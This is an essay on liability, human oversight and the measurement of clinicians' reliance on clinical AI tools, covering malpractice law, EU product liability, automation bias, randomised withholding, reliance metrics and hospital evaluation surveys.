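In practice, responsibility often means that a patient can sue. In a US malpractice case, the patient must show that the doctor's care fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague and that this caused an injury. Using software does not by itself change that standard.

| | The tool was right | The tool was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The doctor followed it** | The advice caused no injury | Liable if a competent doctor would have rejected the advice |
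| **The doctor overrode it** | Liable if a competent doctor would have accepted the advice | The doctor prevented an injury |

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that this protects doctors who stick to standard care, even when a tool correctly recommended something else for a particular patient. The safest course for doctors is then to use AI to confirm what they already planned to do, which would largely waste a tool whose value lies in spotting unusual patients.

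Jurors may not penalize doctors for deferring to AI. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 US adults one of four scenarios in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice and the patient came to harm. When the AI had recommended standard care, accepting the advice reduced the doctor's risk of liability. When it had recommended non-standard care, rejecting the advice gave no similar protection, so accepting it was not clearly riskier.

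Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 US adults about a radiologist whose patient was suing over a missed brain bleed or lung cancer. The table gives the approximate share who sided with the patient.

| What the participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The AI had found the abnormality | 73% | 79% |
| The radiologist had no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI had missed it too | 50% | 64% |

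The radiologist made the same mistake in every row. Jurors were considerably harsher when the radiologist had overridden a correct AI, but they were not clearly more lenient when the radiologist had agreed with a mistaken AI than when there was no AI.

A simple model shows how this could affect the next scan. Let *q* be the radiologist's estimate of the chance that a flagged bleed is real, *s* the chance that a patient with a missed bleed sues, *v* the chance that the patient wins, *K* the cost to the radiologist of losing, and *c* the cost to the radiologist of ordering another scan. On these selfish grounds alone, the radiologist orders the scan when

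*q* > *c*/(*svK*).

If *v* rises from 56% to 73% because the AI flagged the scan, the threshold for *q* falls by 23%. A radiologist who would have ordered another scan at a 4% chance of a bleed now orders one at about 3%. Radiologists are therefore under pressure to act on alerts, even doubtful ones. They are under much less pressure to trust an AI that finds nothing, since a negative result hardly protected the radiologist. Malpractice law might therefore encourage commission errors more than omission errors.

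More deference may sometimes help patients. The Kenyan clinical officers left a lot of good advice unused, and some fear of ignoring a correct alert might have helped. Deference does harm where most alerts are false, as with sepsis.

Jurors who know a tool's error rate can judge a doctor less harshly. When Bernstein and colleagues told participants how often the AI's positive findings were wrong, the share who sided with the patient in the brain-bleed case fell from about 73% to 49%. The change in the lung cancer case was small and could have been due to chance. A doctor whose hospital never obtained those figures could not present them in court.

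These participants each read a short summary alone. A real jury hears expert witnesses and deliberates, most claims settle before trial, and in many countries a judge decides. Doctors are also more likely to act on what they believe about liability than on what jurors would do.

In a short essay, *Automation Bias and the Future of Clinical Responsibility*, Lam proposes protecting doctors who override an AI if they can give a reasonable clinical rationale. Blindly following the AI would be no defence. The proposal is sensible and fairly close to existing negligence law, but it could backfire if only doctors who override the AI have to write down a reason. A doctor at the end of a shift may then accept the advice to avoid the paperwork.

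### When the developer is liable

Liability can also fall on the company that made the tool. In the US, the "learned intermediary" doctrine often lets makers of drugs and devices meet their duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. If courts applied it to software, developers would have a reason to write longer warnings rather than make errors easier to notice.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured patient must prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the developer was careless. Courts can order the developer to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if the developer refuses or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Member states must bring the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that go on sale after that date.

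The developer's liability to the patient stays the same even if someone else's mistake contributed to the harm. If a defective summary leaves out an allergy and the doctor fails to check, the developer cannot reduce the patient's compensation by blaming the doctor, though it may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital afterwards.

The harder question is whether the summary was defective. Courts must consider how a developer presents a product and how people can reasonably be expected to use it. A patient could cite the many experiments on automation bias to argue that doctors can be expected to rely too much on a fluent summary, and that a safe product has to allow for this. The developer would answer that no summary is complete and that it told doctors to check the record. Both arguments are plausible, and courts have not yet chosen between them.

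### Are oversight duties asking for the impossible?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms. He argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore cause harm by making faulty algorithms look acceptable and letting vendors and agencies shift blame to the people overseeing them.

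Much of the medical evidence on wrong advice, training and mandatory clicks supports him. But his critique concerned government decisions, where an official may know a person only through a file. A doctor can also examine the patient or repeat a test, and very experienced radiologists resisted some of the wrong suggestions about mammograms. Clinician review catches some errors, so it is worth keeping as long as nobody assumes it catches them all.

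One reply to Green is that the law can require more than vigilance. Articles 14 and 26 put duties on developers and hospitals, who control most of what makes checking possible. A doctor with thirty patients, each with a risk score, a summary and a draft note, has 90 outputs to check. At two minutes each, that takes three hours. If the doctor has only half an hour, they can check 15. Holding the doctor responsible for all 90 does not give them more time, but the hospital could hire more staff, switch off the least useful tool, or decide which 15 outputs matter most.

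Some errors also take much less work to prevent at the source. Suppose 2,000 doctors each read 20 summaries a day and, for each one, spend 30 seconds searching the record for allergies the software may have missed. That adds up to 333 hours a day. If the developer could make the software find allergies reliably with 2,000 hours of work, the doctors would save that much time in about six working days. The doctor remains the best person to catch what only someone in the room can know, such as that a patient looks much sicker than her numbers.

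This reply answers only part of the objection, because a duty to provide support can also become a formality. A hospital might show an inspector its training certificates and a policy naming the responsible doctor without anyone knowing whether that doctor notices mistakes. Green proposed requiring institutions to justify using an algorithm at all, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to submit that justification to public review before adopting the algorithm.

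Requiring evidence that clinicians catch a tool's errors would matter most where the law already relaxes other safeguards because a clinician is involved. The FDA's fourth criterion, COCIR's proposal for Rule 11 and California's exemption for reviewed messages all rely on a clinician's review, but none requires such evidence. Gathering it would cost money, and a rural hospital could hardly run a trial of every product it buys. The developer could test the design once, with wrong outputs included, but each hospital would still need a way to check whether its own staff do as well on its wards.

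## How can a hospital measure a tool's influence on decisions?

A hospital can know how accurate a tool is without knowing how it affects decisions. *Clinical Domain*, a chapter from a guide to AI for academic medical centres, reports results from Bayesian Health's sepsis platform at Cleveland Clinic. Across more than 760,000 patient encounters, the platform identified 46% more cases of sepsis than older tools, with a tenth of the false alerts, and its alerts came 5.7 hours before antibiotic treatment. These figures describe the alerts. To find out whether the alerts led to earlier antibiotics, the clinic would also need to know when doctors would have prescribed without them.

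### Accuracy can hold steady while decisions get worse

Suppose a tool advises on 1,000 cases each year and is right in 900 of them. Staff check its advice carefully at first, but by the third year they have got used to it being right. For simplicity, assume that anyone who rejects wrong advice decides correctly, and that anyone who rejects right advice decides incorrectly.

| | First year | Third year |
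|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the tool | 90% | 90% |
| Right advice that staff accepted | 870 of 900 | 885 of 900 |
| Wrong advice that staff accepted | 40 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Acceptance rate | 91.0% | 96.5% |
| Correct decisions | 930 | 905 |

Wrong advice misleads staff twice as often, and they make 25 more wrong decisions a year. A hospital that monitored only the tool's accuracy would see no change. It might even welcome the higher acceptance rate as a sign that staff trust a good product.

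Incident reports may not reveal the problem either. Yang, Liu and Liu (2026) point out in *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* that over-reliance may emerge gradually, and that reporting triggered by incidents is poorly suited to detecting slow deterioration. In the example, staff accept 40 more pieces of wrong advice over a year, which is less than one a week, and each may look like an ordinary misjudgement.

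### What logs and case reviews can show

Acceptance and override rates are easy to collect because most software records them automatically. But an acceptance could come from a doctor who examined the patient and agreed, or from one who clicked without reading. The log doesn't contain the right answer, so a hospital can't use it to tell sound agreement from deference. Someone also has to decide what counts as an override. The Kenyan clinical officers often followed a red alert only partly, and a log with two categories would record each of those cases as either an acceptance or an override.

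The time clinicians take to accept a tool's output may help show its influence. *Clinical Domain* recommends monitoring how quickly clinicians sign AI-drafted notes, and treats a signature within 60 seconds as almost certain evidence that they did not review the draft. That threshold is a judgement, not a research finding, and it suits long notes better than short ones. At 240 words a minute, a doctor can read a 120-word follow-up note in half a minute, but needs two and a half minutes for 600 words. A slow signature is weak evidence of review, since the draft may have sat open during a phone call, and some staff will wait before signing once they know about the threshold. Changes over time are more informative. If the same doctors spent two minutes on similar notes in March and 40 seconds in October, the hospital should find out why.

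Edits to drafts are just as ambiguous, as the scribe trial at the University of California, Davis, showed. A hospital can learn more by counting only changes to diagnoses, medicines and allergies. Even then, this count will miss cases where a doctor took a diagnosis from the draft, because that requires no edit.

In a case review, clinicians who were not involved in a case judge both the tool's advice and the final decision. This gives the hospital an expert opinion on the right answer, which the logs lack. Reviewers should reach their own view before they see the tool's output, because it could sway them too. The main drawback is the time required. If a tool is wrong 2% of the time, reviewers have to read about 1,000 randomly chosen cases to find 20 errors, which takes 250 hours at 15 minutes per case. Reviewing only the cases where clinicians overrode the tool would be much quicker, but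 would miss every error that clinicians accepted. Case reviews also cannot establish what a clinician would have done without the tool.

A hospital can also give staff practice cases with known errors, outside live care so that no patient is at risk. One person's result is imprecise, because a clinician who catches three of five errors could have a true rate anywhere from 15% to 95%. But if 40 clinicians each face five errors and together catch 120 of the 200, the estimate for the department is 60%, plus or minus about seven points. The margin will be wider if some errors are much harder to catch than others.

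People who know they are taking a test will probably check more carefully than they do at the end of a shift, so they may catch fewer errors in real work. The planted errors should also resemble those the tool actually makes, and case reviews can supply examples.

### The difference the output makes

None of these measures compares decisions made with the output to decisions made without it. The most direct estimate of influence does:

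influence = rate of an action when clinicians see the output − rate when the software hides it.

Suppose doctors order a lung scan for 42% of patients when they see a risk score, and for 30% of similar patients when they don't. The score's influence is 12 percentage points, or 120 extra scans per 1,000 patients. This compares D(o) with D(∅), averaged over a group. With 100 patients in each group, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −1 to 25 points. With 1,000 in each, it would run from about 8 to 16.

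The 12 points are a net effect. The score must have changed at least 12% of decisions, but in principle it could have changed 72%, by prompting scans for 42% of patients and preventing them for another 30%. The hospital can narrow that range by comparing patients with similar scores, as long as the software still calculates and stores the scores it hides. The invented figures below give the same overall result.

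| Score | Patients in each group | Scanned when doctors saw the score | Scanned when they did not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 400 | 360 (90%) | 180 (45%) | +45 points |
| Low | 600 | 60 (10%) | 120 (20%) | −10 points |
| All | 1,000 | 420 (42%) | 300 (30%) | +12 points |

High scores led to 180 more scans and low scores to 60 fewer, so the score changed at least 24% of decisions. The 60 scans that weren't done are probably more urgent to investigate, because a low score may have reassured a doctor about a patient who had a clot.

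The hospital also has to look at what the scans find. Suppose they reveal a clot in 54 of the 300 patients scanned without a visible score, and in 60 of the 420 scanned with one. Then the 120 extra scans found six more clots, one for every 20 scans, and even that difference could be due to chance. Dividing 60 by 420 would give a much more flattering figure of one clot for every seven scans.

### Hiding the output without harming patients

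Before launch, a hospital can run a tool silently, scoring real patients without showing clinicians the results. The hospital learns how accurate the tool is on its own patients before the tool can affect their outcomes, and how often doctors order the scan without the tool's help. Silent testing of an unproven tool is fairly easy to defend, since patients get the care they would have had anyway. It becomes harder to defend if the hidden scores seem to identify patients whom staff are missing, so the hospital should decide in advance who will review the results, how often, and what finding would end the silent period.

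If a hospital runs a tool silently, with its output hidden from clinicians, it can measure only how often they make a given decision without the output. It can compare that rate with the rate after launch, but other changes between the two periods could also explain a difference. The Polish before-and-after study of colonoscopy has the same weakness.

A staged roll-out deals with much of this problem. Wards receive the tool in random order, because the keenest would otherwise go first, and the wards still waiting serve as a comparison. Suppose scans rise from 30% to 42% on the wards that get the tool first, but also rise from 30% to 36% on the waiting wards because of a new guideline. The tool's effect is then about six percentage points, not 12. Doctors who move between wards may still carry habits with them.

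Making some wards wait for the tool is easy to justify when the hospital cannot train everyone at once. But a roll-out usually commits the hospital to giving every ward the tool before it knows whether the tool helps, so the plan needs a point at which someone can stop the roll-out.

After the roll-out, the software can keep hiding its output for a random share of patients, such as one in ten, a method called randomised withholding. With 5,000 eligible patients a year, it would hide the output for 500 of them, and the estimate of 12 points would have a margin of error of about four points. The hospital could repeat the measurement every year to see whether the tool's influence was growing.

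Withholding a tool's output is the most ethically difficult of these methods, because the hospital hides information it has already decided is worth having. If a tool prevents one serious injury per 1,000 patients, hiding its output for 500 patients a year will lead to one more serious injury every two years on average. That may be acceptable while the benefit is in real doubt, but not for an allergy warning whose value nobody disputes. An ethics committee should review the plan, doctors need a way to reveal the output in an emergency, and the hospital must decide what to tell patients.

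Doctors should also know when the software is withholding a score or alert. If it suppresses an alert without notice, they may take its absence as reassurance and make an omission error that the study caused. A label such as "score withheld" avoids this, though it may make them more careful than usual.

How often clinicians decide correctly without a tool's output can change as they get used to the tool. Suppose doctors made the right decision in 80% of cases before the tool arrived. Three years later, they are right in 84% of cases when they see its output and in 74% when they don't. Withholding the output would show a benefit of ten percentage points, but decisions have improved by only four points since the tool arrived. The other six points offset a decline in unaided decisions, which may have happened because skills faded or cases became harder. A hospital needs both an early silent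 period and later withholding to detect that decline.

### Two rates for appropriate reliance

A large influence could mean that clinicians accept good advice or that they accept all advice. Schemmer and colleagues (2023) proposed two rates that distinguish these possibilities. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), an experiment in which people judged whether reviews were genuine, reproduces their definitions. Each person makes a judgement, sees the AI's advice, and then judges again.

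Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often the person switched to the right answer, as a share of the cases where they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often the person kept the right answer, as a share of the cases where they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

In an invented test, a team of clinicians meets 40 cases of the first type and 20 of the second:

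| First judgement and advice | Cases | Good response | Bad response | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician wrong, tool right | 40 | 28 corrected | 12 rejected right advice | RAIR = 70% |
| Clinician right, tool wrong | 20 | 11 held firm | 9 switched to a wrong answer | RSR = 55% |

The tool improved 28 decisions and made nine worse, a net gain of 19. An override rate would show neither number, because it would combine the 12 mistaken rejections and the 11 sensible ones into 23 overrides and count the nine harmful switches as acceptances. Another team could also have 23 overrides but a net gain of only three, if it corrected 20 of the 40 mistakes and held firm in just three of the 20 cases where the tool was wrong.

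Net gain can mislead as well. Clinicians who followed the tool every time would correct all 40 mistakes and make 20 harmful switches, for a net gain of 20, one more than the team that was checking. A hospital that judged staff by net gain alone would encourage them to stop checking, which would leave little protection if the tool got worse. Net gain also gives a missed clot and a needless scan the same weight.

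In experiments, a design change can improve one rate and worsen the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that RAIR was 0.3% to 32.9% higher (99% confidence interval) when explanations included examples than when they only listed the features behind the advice. But RSR was 1.0% to 24.6% lower (95% confidence interval) with examples than with no explanation. The examples seem to have made advice more persuasive whether or not it was right.

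A single score for appropriate reliance can rise even when people don't override wrong advice more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the overall score by 2.1 or 3.8 points, depending on how the AI presented its advice. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

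Both rates require clinicians to record a judgement before they see the output, which takes time and may change how they respond to the advice. In live care, the right answer may also not be known for weeks, if ever, so hospitals will probably find it easier to calculate the rates from test cases. They will need a fair number of cases, because a result of 11 out of 20 has a 95% confidence interval of about 32% to 77%.

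### What governance proposals ask hospitals to measure

CHAI and the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, issued joint guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, on 17 September 2025 (CHAI, 2025). It recommends that hospitals regularly test each tool's performance, check the quality of its data, assess relevant outcomes, keep a dashboard and report adverse events. It mentions over-reliance as a risk, but its list of things to monitor doesn't include whether clinicians follow wrong output. The nearest item is "confidence in AI tool outputs". If that means asking staff how much they trust a tool, it may reveal little, as Vinas and colleagues' first experiment suggested.

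The guidance's priorities also fit indirect influence poorly. The Joint Commission and CHAI advise checking tools more often if they inform or drive clinical decisions, and only periodically if they just help with documentation. An ambient scribe would probably count as a documentation tool, even though the next doctor may base a prescription on its note. A hospital could instead decide how often to check a tool based on who reads its output and what they do with it, rather than on the product's category.

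Following the guidance is voluntary. In *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026) note that the Joint Commission had not made it a condition of accreditation, which hospitals need to bill insurers. Palmieri and colleagues expect the guidance to matter in court instead, because judges may use respected guidance to decide what counts as reasonable care. A doctor who is sued could cite it to argue that the hospital should have been monitoring the tool.

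The Joint Commission has since launched a voluntary AI certification for healthcare organisations. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that the program covers governance, data management, bias and monitoring, among other areas, but does not validate individual products. A certificate is evidence that a hospital has a process for managing AI. Whether that process includes watching what clinicians do may depend on the hospital.

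The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) comes a little closer to addressing behaviour. The agency invited comments until 1 December 2025 on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, and stressed that it was not proposing policy. Most of its questions are about the device, such as which performance measures companies use and how they detect drift, meaning a change in performance as patients, data or clinical practice change. In one question, the FDA asks how "clinical usage patterns and user interactions" influence a device's performance over time. To cover indirect influence, it would also need to ask how the device affects its users. Any policy that follows would cover only medical devices, so it would leave out most chart summaries.

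Liu and Liu come closest to addressing clinicians' behaviour with their "autonomy safety case" of November 2026. It ties a tool's authority to evidence from the place where the hospital uses it and to the remaining risks. They also propose controls to make human review effective, which a hospital could hardly demonstrate without measuring what reviewers do. Their rules for withholding, downgrading or suspending a tool's actions apply when the conditions that justified those actions no longer hold.

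For Mrs Adler's ward, part of such a case might look like this:

| Part of the case | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Doctors notice when a draft note leaves out a diagnosis they were considering |
| Evidence | In a test on this ward, doctors caught 140 of 200 planted omissions (70%) |
| Remaining risk | Doctors may miss about three in ten omissions, and more on night shifts |
| Condition for continued use | The hospital suspends the draft assessment if the catch rate falls below 60% |

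The condition is the most useful entry because it commits the hospital to act on the measurement. The hospital should also demand such evidence from tools with less authority, since the summary of Mrs Adler's record was only at level A0. Liu and Liu call for independent evaluation of whether the safety case is feasible, how much work it takes and how it affects care.

Other proposals would monitor more than model performance, but may not measure how much clinicians rely on a tool. Duke-Margolis (2026), a health policy institute at Duke University, recommends also monitoring usability and fairness. However, a tool can be so easy to use that nobody questions it. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, in *AI Monitoring*, wants health systems to move from model metrics to patient outcomes. Outcomes matter most, but they also depend on staffing, illness and luck, so a hospital that sees worse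 outcomes would still have to find out whether the tool had misled anyone.

### How many hospitals check their tools

Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed 2023 survey responses from 2,425 US hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, according to the University of Minnesota. Healthcare Dive reports that 61% of the hospitals that used them had tested the models' accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested for bias.

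*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports newer figures from the same annual survey. By 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI. Of those, 82% had checked at least some models for accuracy and 74% for bias, and 79% had evaluated or monitored models after introducing them.

Chang and colleagues found that 80% of hospitals had already checked at least a few models for accuracy in 2023. The share that had checked most or all of their models rose from 63% to 71%. Nong and colleagues' 61% probably refers to this stricter standard, so it would be wrong to conclude that accuracy checks rose from 61% to 82% in a year. The share that had checked most or all of their models for bias rose from 44% to 57%.

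The stricter standard also shows large gaps between hospitals. The table below includes critical access hospitals, which are mostly remote and have fewer than 25 beds.

| US hospitals in 2024 | Use predictive AI | Of those, checked most or all models for accuracy | For bias | After introduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Members of a hospital group | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
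| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Critical access | 50% | 59% | 47% | 47% |

Hospitals reported this themselves, usually through the chief information officer, and only about half of those surveyed responded. Between 15% and 21% of respondents, depending on the question, did not know whether their hospital had done the check. That is worrying because the survey went to the person who should know most about the hospital's software.

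None of the questions is about whether a hospital measures what clinicians do with the output. They cover accuracy, bias, and "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring", and a hospital could satisfy the last of these by recalculating a model's AUROC once a year. They also concern only predictive models, although hospitals now use generative AI more widely, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*. The share of hospitals that measure influence is therefore unknown, but probably much lower than 58%.

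### Who can afford to measure influence?

Nong's team suggested that hospitals skip evaluation because of cost, a lack of technical skill or financial incentive, or a belief that nobody requires it, according to AHCJ's *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* adds that local testing was more common at hospitals with higher profit margins and at those that had built their own models. Testing is therefore less common where it is most needed, since a hospital that buys a model knows less about it than one that built it. HTI-5 may widen this gap by ending developers' duty to supply validation results.

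Palmieri and colleagues point out that nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and that many could not conduct an independent audit. They also question whether thousands of hospitals should each repeat the same work. State licensing agencies do much of the work of checking doctors' competence, so hospitals don't have to start from scratch, but no such agency exists for AI. CHAI proposed a network of private laboratories to vet algorithms. The Trump administration opposes the idea, and critics worry that CHAI, which has many industry members, could entrench the largest vendors.

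A central laboratory could do much of the accuracy testing, though hospitals would still need some local data. It could do less to measure influence, which depends on each hospital's staffing, habits and workload. But hospitals could share the work of writing test cases, which takes the most time. Suppose experts need 100 hours to write 20 cases with planted errors, and 30 clinicians at each hospital need an hour each to work through them. A hospital would spend 130 hours doing this alone, but only 32 if 50 hospitals split the writing time equally.

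Randomised withholding also needs cooperation between hospitals. If a small hospital with 200 eligible patients a year hid the output for one in ten, the smaller group would have only 20 patients, and its estimate of 12 points would have a margin of error of about 21 points. Pooling data from 25 such hospitals could reduce the margin to about four points. The pooled figure would be an average, so it might change little even if staff at one hospital accepted nearly everything the tool suggested. Each hospital would therefore still need to run the shared test cases with its own staff.
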